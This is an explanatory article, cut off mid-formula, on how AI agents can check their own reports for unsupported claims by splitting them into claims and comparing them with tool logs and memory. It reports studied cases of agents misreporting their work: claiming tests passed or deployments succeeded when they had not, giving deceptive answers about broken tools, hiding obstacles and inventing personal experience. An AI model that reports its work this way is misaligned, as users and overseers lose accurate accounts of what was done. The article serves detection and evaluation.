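# How language-model agents can screen their own output for unsupported claims

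## What an unsupported claim is and how an output is split into claims

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system that learns to predict text, works through a task in steps. At each step the model picks an action, such as running a web search, opening a document or executing code. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result, and this repeats until the model writes a report for the user. Unlike a chatbot in an ordinary exchange, an agent chooses the next step itself. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that do scientific research, counts a system as an agent only if the system, and not a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of the work.

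The agent's log is a record of its tool calls, their results and its writes to memory, kept by software rather than by the model. Its memory is a store of notes that the model writes and reads back in later steps or conversations. The log shows what happened, while the notes can be wrong about it. Outsiders often see neither the log nor the memory. Of the 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. An agent that screens its own report before release has an advantage over outsiders because it has access to its log.

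Screening works on claims. A claim is the smallest statement in an output that can be true or false on its own.

### Unsupported and false

An unsupported claim is one that the evidence available to the agent does not back, whether or not it is true. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), a method for grading long machine-written texts, checks whether a given source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true in general. Its data, biographies checked against Wikipedia, include an example of a true statement that the source does not support and one of a false statement that it does.

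One biography from the search-based service PerplexityAI placed Zamfir Arbore on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. This is true, but Arbore's own Wikipedia page does not mention it, and the annotator marked the statement as not supported. Min and colleagues class that as an annotation error, since the page on *Românul* confirms the fact. An agent that had opened only Arbore's page would likewise have no evidence for its true claim. A claim can also be supported but false, as when another biography credited the film *Kick* with winning its director, Sajid Nadiadwala, several debut awards. A sentence in Wikipedia backs this almost word for word, but a Wikipedia table correctly lists one award.

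So a check for support can be no more reliable than the evidence it uses. Its advantage is that the agent can do it with the information it already has, which is rarely enough to check whether a claim is true.

Models produce unsupported claims partly because training on next-word prediction rewards a plausible continuation even where the model lacks the fact ("Checking claims that have no source" covers how often current models guess). The problem is worse for rare subjects. In Min and colleagues' tests, Wikipedia supported 80% of ChatGPT's statements about the best-known people but only 16% of those about the most obscure. *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) found more unsupported claims towards the end of a text, in part because later sentences build on earlier mistakes. Giving the models retrieved documents raised the overall level of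 support but did not remove the decline. Those models are now old, and the exact rates will have changed. An agent can also make unsupported claims about its own work, because "I ran the tests" is a plausible sentence even if the log contains no test run.

### A running example and four kinds of claim

The following example is invented, down to the town. A user asks an agent whether a town's trial of free buses worked, and the agent writes:

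> I read the council's evaluation in full. After buses became free, ridership rose 12%, and free fares caused the rise. A university study found the same. The town has about 90,000 people, and in my experience advising councils, such trials are popular. It is an inspiring story.

The agent cites the council's evaluation (source 1) for the second sentence and a web address (source 2) for the third. Six claims need checking.

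| | Claim | Cited source | What the evidence shows | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | "I read the council's evaluation in full" | None | The log shows 12 of 40 pages opened | The agent's own actions |
| C2 | "ridership rose 12%" | Source 1 | The figure covers only the three trial routes | The world, with a source |
| C3 | "free fares caused the rise" | Source 1 | The evaluation's wording is "coincided with" | The world, with a source |
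| C4 | "a university study found the same" | Source 2 | The address never existed | The world, with a source |
| C5 | "the town has about 90,000 people" | None | Nothing in the log bears on it | The world, without a source |
| C6 | "in my experience advising councils, such trials are popular" | None | The agent has never advised a council | The agent itself |

The last column sorts the claims by the evidence that could settle them. For a claim about the agent's own actions, the evidence is the log, which usually settles the matter because the software either recorded 40 opened pages or did not. For a claim about the world with a source, the evidence is the cited document. C4 belongs here because the agent offers a source, though the check ends early if nobody can find that source. For a claim about the world without a source, such as C5, the agent must either search for evidence or estimate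 how far to trust the model's recall. C5 may well be true, but it is unsupported until the agent finds evidence for it.

Claims about the agent itself concern what it is or has experienced, such as having a body, a career or a memory of last year. Whether they are true depends on facts about the system, such as which model it runs, which tools it has and what its memory store contains. C6 is awkward because it combines a claim about the world (free-bus trials are popular) with a claim about the agent (it has advised councils), and the second serves as evidence for the first. Treating C6 as one claim preserves that link.

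### Measuring a check

A check flags a claim by marking it as possibly unsupported. It can fail by missing an unsupported claim or by flagging a supported one. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims, 200 of them unsupported, and a check flags 240 claims, 160 of them correctly. Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the check flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, here 160 of 240, or about 67%. The false-flag rate is the share of supported claims that the check flags, here 80 of 800, or 10%.

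A check's precision falls as unsupported claims become rarer. Suppose a check catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. If only 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, it flags 40 correctly and 95 wrongly, so its precision is about 30%. Precision measured on a test set full of errors is therefore a poor guide to how the check will perform on a careful agent's output.

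Many checks return a score rather than a yes or no. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well such a score ranks claims. It is the chance that the check ranks a randomly chosen unsupported claim as worse than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not measure calibration, which is whether a score of 0.8, for example, means an 80% chance of support (see "Setting thresholds and calibrating the scores").

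Studies of claim checking also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. "Factual precision" in FActScore and its successors is different from precision as defined above. It is the share of a text's claims that the source supports, so it measures the text rather than the check.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

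The reason to split at all is that sentences are too mixed to judge whole. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 pieces of information in the average ChatGPT sentence and found that 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported ones. They therefore broke each text into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and scored a response $y$ with atomic facts $A_y$ against a knowledge source $C$ as

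$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a supported fact and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it does not decline. On biographies, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%, although PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying from the right Wikipedia page. The formula gives every fact equal weight. In the running example a slip about the town's population would cost as much as the false statement of cause, which is hardly how the user would see it.

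SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced the fixed source with Google Search and went beyond biographies. It extracts claims, rewrites vague references in them, and then drops those it rates as irrelevant. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), who developed a rival method called VERISCORE, found that SAFE's relevance step discarded claims worth checking and that its extraction step produced items such as "3.2 is a number." VERISCORE extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the modifiers needed to identify it. To extract them, the model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after. In 360 comparisons, human annotators preferred SAFE's list of claims only 26 times.

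VeriScore also fixes a flaw in FActScore, which gives a perfect score to a text whose only claim is a safe one. If $S$ of a response's $n$ claims are supported, and $K$ is the typical number of claims for that kind of question, then precision is $S/n$, recall is $\min(S/K, 1)$, and the score is their harmonic mean. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a study of training models to write only what they are sure of, uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims.

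But a selective splitter can also drop checkable claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compares which pieces of information several splitters kept from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers, using GPT-4o throughout. VeriScore excluded 97% of the uncheckable pieces but captured only 56% of the checkable ones. SAFE captured 87% of the checkable pieces but excluded only 26% of the uncheckable ones. Claimify, the paper's own splitter, achieved about 88% on both measures. For an agent that screens itself, the capture rate matters more, because an uncheckable piece wastes only a little computing time, whereas a claim the splitter misses reaches the user unchecked.

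### Splitting step by step

The first step is to split compound sentences into separate claims. "After buses became free, ridership rose 12%, and free fares caused the rise" becomes C2, that ridership rose 12% after buses became free, and C3, that free fares caused the rise. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) does part of this with a grammar parser, which looks for two clauses that each have their own subject and verb and does not split plain lists such as "Paris and Berlin". On a sample of 200 claims, the parser wrongly labelled 4% as compound, compared with 19% for a simple search for words such as "and" and "because".

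Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show how a sentence about plastic-bag bans in California and New York can end up as "California exists". Splitting too finely can also remove the one part of a claim worth checking. If C3 is split into "fares were free" and "ridership rose", the evaluation supports both for the trial routes, but the unsupported word "caused" is gone. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, guard against this by having the model list the relations in a sentence (cause, time, comparison, attribution, negation and others) before splitting it. *VeriFact* (2025) adds a second pass after splitting, which looks for relations that the splitter missed and adds a claim for each.

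The next step is to replace pronouns and other references with what they refer to, so that each claim can be checked on its own. Tran and colleagues use the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein's 1905 theory and his 1921 Nobel Prize. Splitting it produces "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", and a repair step then puts the name back. In the running example, "the same" in C4 has to become "that free fares caused a rise in ridership" before anyone can look for the study. If the context doesn't make the meaning clear, as in "They will update the policy next year" with no sign of who "they" are or which policy is meant, Claimify sets the whole sentence aside. An agent checking its own output has a better option because it can rewrite the sentence.

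The third step restores qualifiers that splitting removed. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Shortening this to "France has a population of 64.5 million" drops the date and the exclusion. But if everything stays in one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim fail even when the rest is right. *TriQua* therefore stores a core statement with its qualifiers attached as separate parts, so that a checker can report which part fails.

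The words restored to a claim must come from the agent's own text or the user's question, never from the cited source. C2 lacks the words "on the three trial routes", which appear in the evaluation. If the splitter added them, the unsupported claim would become a supported one and pass, but the user would still read the original sentence. Liu and colleagues inspected VeriScore's output and found that it sometimes adds context with no basis in the text. Claimify puts inferred words in brackets, which at least leaves them visible.

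Last, the splitter discards statements that no evidence could settle, such as "It is an inspiring story." An agent cannot simply borrow the published methods for this step, because they were built to compare texts with Wikipedia or a search engine. VeriScore leaves out personal experience, and its human annotators faulted SAFE for including items such as "My grandpa assembled a TV." That rule would discard C6 before it could be checked, and might well discard C1 too, since no search engine can show which pages an agent opened. A splitter for agents needs a narrower rule that keeps first-person statements so that they can be checked against the log.

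### When splitting changes the verdict

Splitters rarely introduce factual errors. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors compared 410 extracted claims with the responses they came from and found one factual error. Another 13 claims, about 3%, made no sense without the surrounding text. Claims that read well but have lost part of their original meaning are a more serious problem.

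Metropolitansky and Larson describe a podcast about electric vehicles on which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. The extracted claim, "John Smith supports government regulations", looks complete but leaves out the context of electric vehicles. A search may then find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, and the check would reject the claim even though its source sentence was accurate. To see how often this happens, they wrote a second version of each claim with all the available context restored, gathered evidence for each version separately, and compared the verdicts.

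Across four splitters and two search engines, the short and full versions of a claim received different verdicts in 11.5% to 13.5% of cases. For 6.5% to 8.2% of all claims, the short version passed and the full version failed, so a screening system that checked the short version would miss an unsupported claim. For another 4.4% to 5.9%, the short version failed and the full version passed, which would produce a false flag. A further 7% to 10% passed in both versions, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one, so the right verdict was based on the wrong evidence. Part of the disagreement must come from the search engines and the verifying model, and the full version is itself a model's rewrite. Even so, a loss of context that reverses roughly one verdict in eight limits the accuracy of any check that runs after the splitter.

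The number of claims an output is split into also affects how well the checking works. Magomere and colleagues compared splitters on six test settings, using the same evidence-checking model in most cases. A FActScore-style splitter produced about 23 claims per input and reached a macro-F1 of 65.5%. Their own splitter, trained to suit the checker, produced about 8 and reached 71.8%. Splitting too little caused a worse problem, which the average score doesn't show. On a set of long Copilot responses, a splitter that left inputs nearly whole, at 1.7 claims each, caught only 8% of the unsupported answers, while theirs caught 50%. Their explanation is that an unsupported answer usually contains plenty of true material, so a search on the whole answer finds support for that material and misses the error.

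Splitting often does not help with short claims when the evidence is already available. Liu and colleagues found that a strong model scored 86.2% when judging the claim whole and 85.9% with their own splitter. With a smaller model, the scores were 87.6% and 83.5%. Their splitter was too strict because one rejected piece meant rejecting the whole claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) had already reported that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), turning numerical claims into yes-or-no sub-questions lowered accuracy because some of the questions led the model into side issues. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) attributes the harm to treating fragments as complete statements. In its experiments, replacing a rigid who-what-when template with ordinary atomic claims removed most of the loss on short claims.

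Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer the best account of why the results conflict. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims and had people mark the passages relevant to each. A model reached a macro-F1 of 0.564 when it judged the rumours whole, and 0.627 when it was given the sub-claims, each with its own passages and correct verdict. When every sub-claim came with the same full set of evidence, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. On a second dataset, without verdicts for the sub-claims, splitting claims and repeating the full evidence for each sub-claim lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

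The 0.627 is an upper bound, because no working system has the correct verdicts in advance. With model-predicted verdicts, matched evidence still gave 0.596, while repeated evidence fell to 0.434. Matched passages without verdicts gave 0.549, slightly worse than not splitting. An agent should therefore split its long sentences, leave short claims whole, and find a separate passage for each claim. C2 and C3 cite the same evaluation, but the sentence that limits the ridership figure to three routes has no bearing on cause.

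Even perfect claim-by-claim checking can pass text that misleads readers. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a generated paragraph about Dick Hanley that combines facts about different people of that name. Wikipedia supports every atomic fact in it, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%, even though it describes a man who never existed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it covers that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It adds that a sound claim can still mislead through what readers infer from it. The bus report could have the same problem after correction. The agent might replace C2 and C3 with "Fares on three routes became free. Ridership on those routes rose 12%." Both sentences would pass, but most readers would still conclude that the free fares caused the rise.

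## Checking what the agent says about itself and its own actions

Claims C1 and C6 in the bus report need a self-attribution check. This check compares what the agent says that it, a user, a tool or a source said or did with the record of who actually said or did it.

Papers use different terms for this kind of check. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, describe an "audit" of an agent's "self-description", while Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, look for "unfaithful reporting". Both compare an agent's statements about itself with records that software kept. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own, which is a separate problem despite the name (see "Asking the model to review its own text").

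### The check step by step

The agent first collects every claim, stated or implied, that it, a user or a tool did something. First-person sentences are easy to find, but "All tests pass" also implies that someone ran the tests. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) extracted 20,641 claims from coding agents' final reports. About 63% described an action, 32% an outcome such as passing tests, and 5% something the agent had not done. A filter that looked only for "I" would miss many of the outcome claims.

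For each claim, the agent then names the log entry that would exist if the claim were true. It should do this before reading the log, because a model that has already seen the log may settle for the closest entry. Ikeda and Ishikawa regard naming the entry as a judgement about how the system works, not a measurement, and advise checking that judgement too.

An ordinary program searches the log for the entry and returns one of three verdicts. A claim is supported if the entry exists and matches. It is contradicted if the log shows something incompatible, or if the log lacks an entry that the software would certainly have made. Otherwise it is unresolved. Contradicted and unresolved claims both count as unsupported because neither has evidence behind it, but the agent can correct a contradicted claim from the log, while it has to look further to settle an unresolved one.

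The table applies the check to C1, C6 and three sentences that the same agent might have added to its report.

| Claim | Entry that should exist | What the records show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: "I read the council's evaluation in full" | Successful openings of all 40 pages | 12 different pages opened | Contradicted |
| C6: "in my experience advising councils, such trials are popular" | An earlier session in which the agent advised a council | A complete history with no such session | Contradicted |
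| "As you asked, I left out the costs" | A user message asking for this | No message mentions costs | Contradicted |
| "The search tool found no other studies" | A search that ran and returned no studies | A search that ended in an error | Contradicted |
| "I weighed both sides carefully" | None that the software could make | Nothing relevant | Unresolved |

For C1, the program finds the successful calls that opened source 1, counts the distinct pages they opened, and compares that count with the length of the document. It counts distinct pages because an agent that opened the same 12 pages four times would have 48 openings in its log. The correction also comes from the log: "I read 12 of the evaluation's 40 pages."

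To check C6, the program has to search the history of past sessions as well as the log of the current task, because the agent might have advised a council in an earlier session. If that history is complete and contains no such session, C6 is contradicted. If the operator deletes old sessions after a month and the search finds nothing, the verdict is unresolved, because the relevant session may have been deleted. The agent should not release the sentence in either case. Cutting the words about experience leaves "such trials are popular", which is a new claim about the world and needs its own check (see "Checking claims that have no source").

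An agent can check a claim that it did not do something by searching its log for entries that contradict the claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted a statement such as "I did not modify the config" as supported when no log entry recorded an action on the named file. A missing entry is weaker evidence than a matching one, because a script can change a file that the command running it never names.

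The program should search the log, not the agent's plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the sequence of steps in the agent's plan, log and final report across 2,327 coding sessions. When the agent followed its plan, the report tended to match the log. The further the agent departed from its plan, the more the report resembled the plan rather than the log (rank correlation 0.55). A to-do list with every item ticked is therefore poor evidence that the agent did the work. The agent's notes are no better evidence (see "Acting on a flagged claim and keeping it out of memory").

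### When the log entry exists but the claim is wrong

Finding the right kind of log entry is often not enough to confirm a claim. Yang and colleagues studied SWE-chat, the public collection of sessions between software developers and coding agents that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used. They classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. About 4% (13) misstated whether or when an action took place or what it changed, while 69% (235) overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes when the agent had made real edits and the tests had passed. A program that checked only whether the action took place would accept many of these overstatements.

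The sample favours errors that users notice. A repair that doesn't work is easier to notice than a test that never ran, so invented actions may be more common than the 4% found in the sample. The cases still show what a log entry has to match.

One agent pushed a repair and reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy". The health result was real, but it came from an older version because the new one had not started. Another agent was updating a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a branch in the main repository, and the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the pull request was not updated. A third agent tested a plugin against a simulated client and told the user that it "should start normally". It hung when the user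 tried it with the real program.

The expected entry should therefore specify the target, the version and the conditions of the test. It should also include a time, because a test run supports "all tests pass" only if the agent ran it after the last edit. The program also needs the full result. One agent cut a code checker's output down to the line with its file count (236) and fix count (zero), then reported "All clean." That line shows only that the checker finished. A later run found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside warnings.

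C1, "I read the council's evaluation in full", has a similar problem. It would pass if the log showed that the agent had opened all 40 pages, but the log would show only that the software delivered the text to the model, not that the model understood it. The agent can make the more modest claim "I opened all 40 pages" and compare what it says about the evaluation with its text (see "Scoring whether the cited evidence supports the claim"). C2 would fail that comparison even if the agent had opened every page.

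### Matching by program and by model

A program can search for a file name, a command or a page number, but it can't easily decide whether a log supports a claim like "All changes are in place". Most working systems therefore pass such claims to a language model. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used rules to settle 45% of their claims and gave nearly all the rest to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic.

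The model accepted too many claims. The researchers checked 99 of its verdicts by hand and found that it had accepted 67% of the claims, while the human reader accepted only 36%. The model caught 26 of the 63 claims that the reader found unsupported, a recall of 41%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about how many of the claims in the reports were false.

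Yang and colleagues had much better results on the same collection with FaithDetector, a checker built on OpenAI's far stronger GPT-6 Astra. The model reads the report and everything before it in the session, and checks for the kinds of error found in the admitted cases. On 2,356 claims from a separate random sample, it had a recall of 87%, a precision of 91% and a false-flag rate of about 2%. When they just asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, recall was 60% and precision 79%. This suggests that an agent should give its checker a list of specific errors to look for, although the experiment did not isolate the effect of the list. The human labels are also open to question, because one author made them and another verified them, and they may share errors with the detector.

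In this sample, 37% of 435 reports contained at least one unfaithful claim, and the detection figures imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful. If a more careful agent made only 5% unfaithful claims, the same recall and false-flag rate would give a precision of about 67%.

An agent that is still working can often produce evidence that its log lacks. In one case, an agent reported that installing some packages had generated a particular file. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded, which the human annotators accepted as enough. FaithDetector wrongly flagged the claim because the agent had never looked for the file afterwards. An agent that gets this flag before releasing its report can quickly check by listing the directory. Yang and colleagues had only transcripts and could not restore the original working environments, and they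 had to leave 56 of the 395 claims they first collected unresolved.

### Claims about memory and the Lita audit

Agents that keep notes across conversations also make claims about what they remember and how they have changed. Ikeda and Ishikawa audited such claims by Lita, a companion agent that they built and ran on Slack for about a month with nine colleagues. Lita started conversations unprompted. Its long-term memory had three layers: facts about each user, a model of each user's habits, and a first-person account of how Lita was changing.

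The software was meant to accumulate knowledge in the habits and self-account layers by comparing each new observation Lita wrote with the stored ones. When it found a match, it was supposed to raise the old entry's confidence from its starting value of 0.3 instead of storing a duplicate. It split each entry into words at the spaces and counted two entries as a match if they shared three words. Lita's entries were in Japanese, which does not put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as one long word and could never find a match. Confidence stayed at 0.3 for all 402 observations about users and 184 about Lita.

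The failure affected which observations about users the software kept. The store held only three observations of each type per user, and when it was full the software deleted the one with the lowest confidence. Every entry had a confidence of 0.3, so it deleted the oldest. The software discarded 73.6% of the observations about users, and the people who talked most lost the largest share. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the most active user and 10 of 15 about the least active.

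The audit compared Lita's self-description with the users' ratings, the logs of what Lita wrote to memory, and the source code. Ikeda and Ishikawa had Claude Opus 4.6 draft seven statements from Lita's stored self-account for the users to rate, then revised the statements. The users also answered a questionnaire about Lita's memory and their relationship with it. In the table, 50% is the midpoint of the rating scale.

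| Claim about Lita | Users' rating | What the records show | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered past conversations | 66.7% | All 253 stored facts survived, and Lita retrieved 39 of them more than once | Supported |
| Understood the user's interests | 50.0% | The user model never accumulated and lost 73.6% of its observations | Unresolved |
| Changed through conversations with everyone | 1 of 9 agreed | The self-account never accumulated | Unresolved |
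| Is sensitive to sound | 72.2% | Sound words in 18.2% of Lita's unprompted messages and 3.5% of users' messages | Supported |
| Finds meaning in small things | 80.6% | No measure | Unresolved |

The records contradict any claim that the accumulation step worked, but they are not enough to establish whether Lita understood its users' interests. Lita may have understood something about them, because the surviving 26.4% of the observations still reached the model and the layer of stored facts worked as intended. Since the evidence does not justify calling the claim of understanding true or false, a check needs a third verdict, "unresolved". Ikeda and Ishikawa require a reason with each such verdict, so that a reader can tell whether nobody examined the claim or the records were insufficient.

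The same difficulty arose in estimating how much Lita would have accumulated with a working comparison step. GPT-4o judged whether each new entry in Lita's self-account added anything to the stored ones, and merged 25.5% of them. But two human coders who applied the same written criterion to a sample of pairs agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.02). Using the coders' judgements to correct the model's errors raised the estimate to 37.5%, 52% or 63%, depending on whose judgements were used. A yes-or-no answer on whether Lita "would have learned" would have hidden that disagreement.

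User ratings cannot replace the check. A user notices when an agent recalls last week's conversation, but can't tell from the conversation that the software has deleted hundreds of observations. With nine users, most of them in sessions under five minutes, the study is too small to show how far people in general credit agents with memory that isn't there. The questionnaire was also anonymous, so nobody could link a rating to a log. The evidence that the two memory layers failed comes directly from the code and the write logs, so it does not depend on the ratings.

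Some of an agent's descriptions of itself can't be checked against any record. Software can count sound words, as Ikeda and Ishikawa did, but it can't record whether an agent finds meaning in small things or weighed both sides carefully. Such claims rarely tell the user anything about the task, so the agent can usually delete them.

### Invented experience

C6 is a mild case of invented autobiography. *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) measured how often a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, made up a past for itself. When a user described a personal experience and asked for a similar one in return, the model invented one on about 40% of turns. It made up pets, a working-class childhood and a recent break-up. The rate was still 22% under a plain assistant prompt, so role-play instructions don't fully explain the behavior.

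The rate depends heavily on the conversation. In Chen's first test, users sought support from the model without inviting it to share experiences, and it almost never invented a past. A request for a report on bus fares barely invites the model to share experiences either, so 40% is not an estimate of how often claims like C6 appear in research reports.

An instruction not to claim a personal past cut the rate of invented pasts from 0.39 to 0.01, while an unrelated instruction did not remove them. Chen argues that any first-person past must be invented because a model has no autobiography. That is true of childhoods and break-ups, but an agent with a log can truthfully report that it opened a file yesterday, and a blanket ban would suppress that report too. An agent could instead forbid all claims to a body, a childhood or a career, and check its other statements about the past against the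 log.

### Missing inputs and broken tools

Agents also describe inputs they never received. OpenAI tested this by removing all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. *Introducing GPT-5* reports that o3, the company's earlier reasoning model, still answered confidently about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds two tests closer to an agent's work. Both count an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. When browsing tools were broken, o3 gave deceptive answers in 61% of cases and GPT-5 in 11%. On coding tasks with an obstacle the agent could not remove, such as missing network access, the rates were 47% for o3 and 17% for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. These rates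 are more than a year old, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still includes tests for coding deception and a broken search tool.

A program can catch the missing-image error by checking the user's message for an attachment before the agent releases any statement about what an image shows. Errors from broken tools are slightly harder to catch because the log still contains the call. A program that checks only whether a search was run will pass "The search tool found no other studies" even if the search failed. It also has to read the status that the tool returned, since a failed search gives no evidence about whether other studies exist.

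### What the report leaves out

The self-attribution check starts from sentences in the report, so it cannot find an obstacle that the agent never mentions. OpenAI's announcement of its latest models, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that in two tests the new models omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. According to the announcement, extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception".

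Most omissions are harmless. Across 5,115 of the 5,851 SWE-chat sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a final report referred to about one in eleven of the agent's actions. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report four claims, and a report that listed every action would be as long as the log. The generous model in their study could only have overcounted the actions mentioned, so its failure does not undermine this result. The low share of actions mentioned doesn't show that the reports are false.

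Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested whether the missing information matters. They had models write 4,799 questions about what happened during 37 coding tasks and answer them from different records. A model that read only the agent's reports scored 52.0%, and one that read the full record scored 92.7%. The agents themselves scored 93.6% when asked directly, so they could supply most of what their reports left out. On questions that two models both rated as relevant to a supervisor's decisions, the gap between the reports and the full record was still 36 points. In one task, the agent discovered that under certain settings a password change could cause a server error on the user's other devices, but its reports did not convey this.

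To find such omissions, a program can list the log entries that a user might need to know about, such as failed calls, missing files and skipped tests, and the agent can then check that the report covers each one. A brief mention may not be enough. In Xu and colleagues' study, two human annotators attributed more than half of the missing information to things that the reports mentioned in too little detail. Adding another bare mention did not help a reader answer the questions, but adding the relevant evidence from the log raised the score by about 19 points.

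The reverse check matters most after a correction. If the agent deletes C1, the false statement about reading the evaluation, the self-attribution check has nothing left to flag. But the user still doesn't know that the agent never opened 28 of the 40 pages.

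## Screening with lists of words and phrases

Searching a report for words on a list, called a blocklist, is one of the least compute-intensive checks an agent can run, because it needs neither a second model nor the log. The agent can ban the listed words from its output, or it can send any sentence containing them to a stronger check, such as a search of the log, to decide whether the sentence has support.

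Amazon Web Services' *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter that looks for exact matches to a list of up to 10,000 entries, each at most three words long. If the developer sets the action to "BLOCK", the filter replaces the response with a fixed message. If the action is "NONE", the filter leaves the response unchanged and only reports the match, which the agent's software can treat as a trigger.

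When a listed phrase appears in a supported sentence, using it as a trigger leads to one unnecessary check, but banning it removes something true. Banning cautious words can also push an agent to make stronger claims with no more evidence. For example, an agent that may not write "the tests should now pass" can comply by writing "the tests pass".

### What a word can hint at

Claims that contain certain phrases are more likely to lack evidence. "In my experience" implies experience that the agent probably doesn't have. "Studies show" refers to research without naming any. "Should now work" is a prediction, often used where the agent could have reported a test result.

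Developers of coding agents already use certain phrases as triggers for checking a claim. Superpowers' *verification-before-completion*, a set of instructions for such agents, treats "should", "probably" and "seems to" as signals to stop and run the check. *Metacognitive AI*, a developer's account of nine months with a similar system, adds "I believe", "looks correct" and "I'm confident". Small programs called hooks intercept the agent's output and flag these words, and the agent must replace them with evidence. For example, instead of writing "Tests should pass", the agent must run the tests and paste in the output.

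The developer says completion reports improved, but had no control group and added the word list after two other changes, so the effect of the list alone is unknown. The article also goes too far in treating any word on the list as proof that the agent skipped a check. An agent that has tested a program on one machine is right to say that the program "should" work on another.

When an agent finds "studies show" in its output, it should check whether a source accompanies the phrase. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise chatbot answers, counts wording that invokes research or experts separately from identifiable sources. It also warns that a source missing from a saved conversation may still have been visible to the user. An agent should therefore check its text against the list with the citations still attached.

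Hedging is a weak signal of error. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They asked each question once in full and once with its subject removed, and noted whether the answer contained words such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But a screen that flagged only hedged answers would miss 75.3% of the wrong answers and flag 11% of the correct ones. Ranking answers as hedged, plain or emphatic gave an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

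Models hedged only slightly more often when they had to guess what a question was about. Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to the full ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study measured whether answers were true, not whether they were supported, but there is little reason to expect agents to hedge unsupported claims more reliably.

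The likely reason, according to *Anchored Confabulation* (2026), is that wording shows how a model expresses uncertainty, not whether the uncertainty is warranted. Its word-based detector combined hedging phrases with features such as answer length and the share of names and numbers, and did about as well as chance at deciding which answers needed more work. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) also found that signals based on wording were worst at detecting confabulated answers, which contain no verbal cues. So a match can justify a closer check, but the absence of a match is almost no evidence that a claim is supported.

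### Four places where a list can act

The simplest place for a list is the prompt, where the developer tells the model which words to avoid. How well this works depends on how strongly the model is inclined to use them. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and forbade that answer. If $P_0$ is the probability that the model gives the word when nobody forbids it, the chance that it breaks the ban is roughly

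$$p = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

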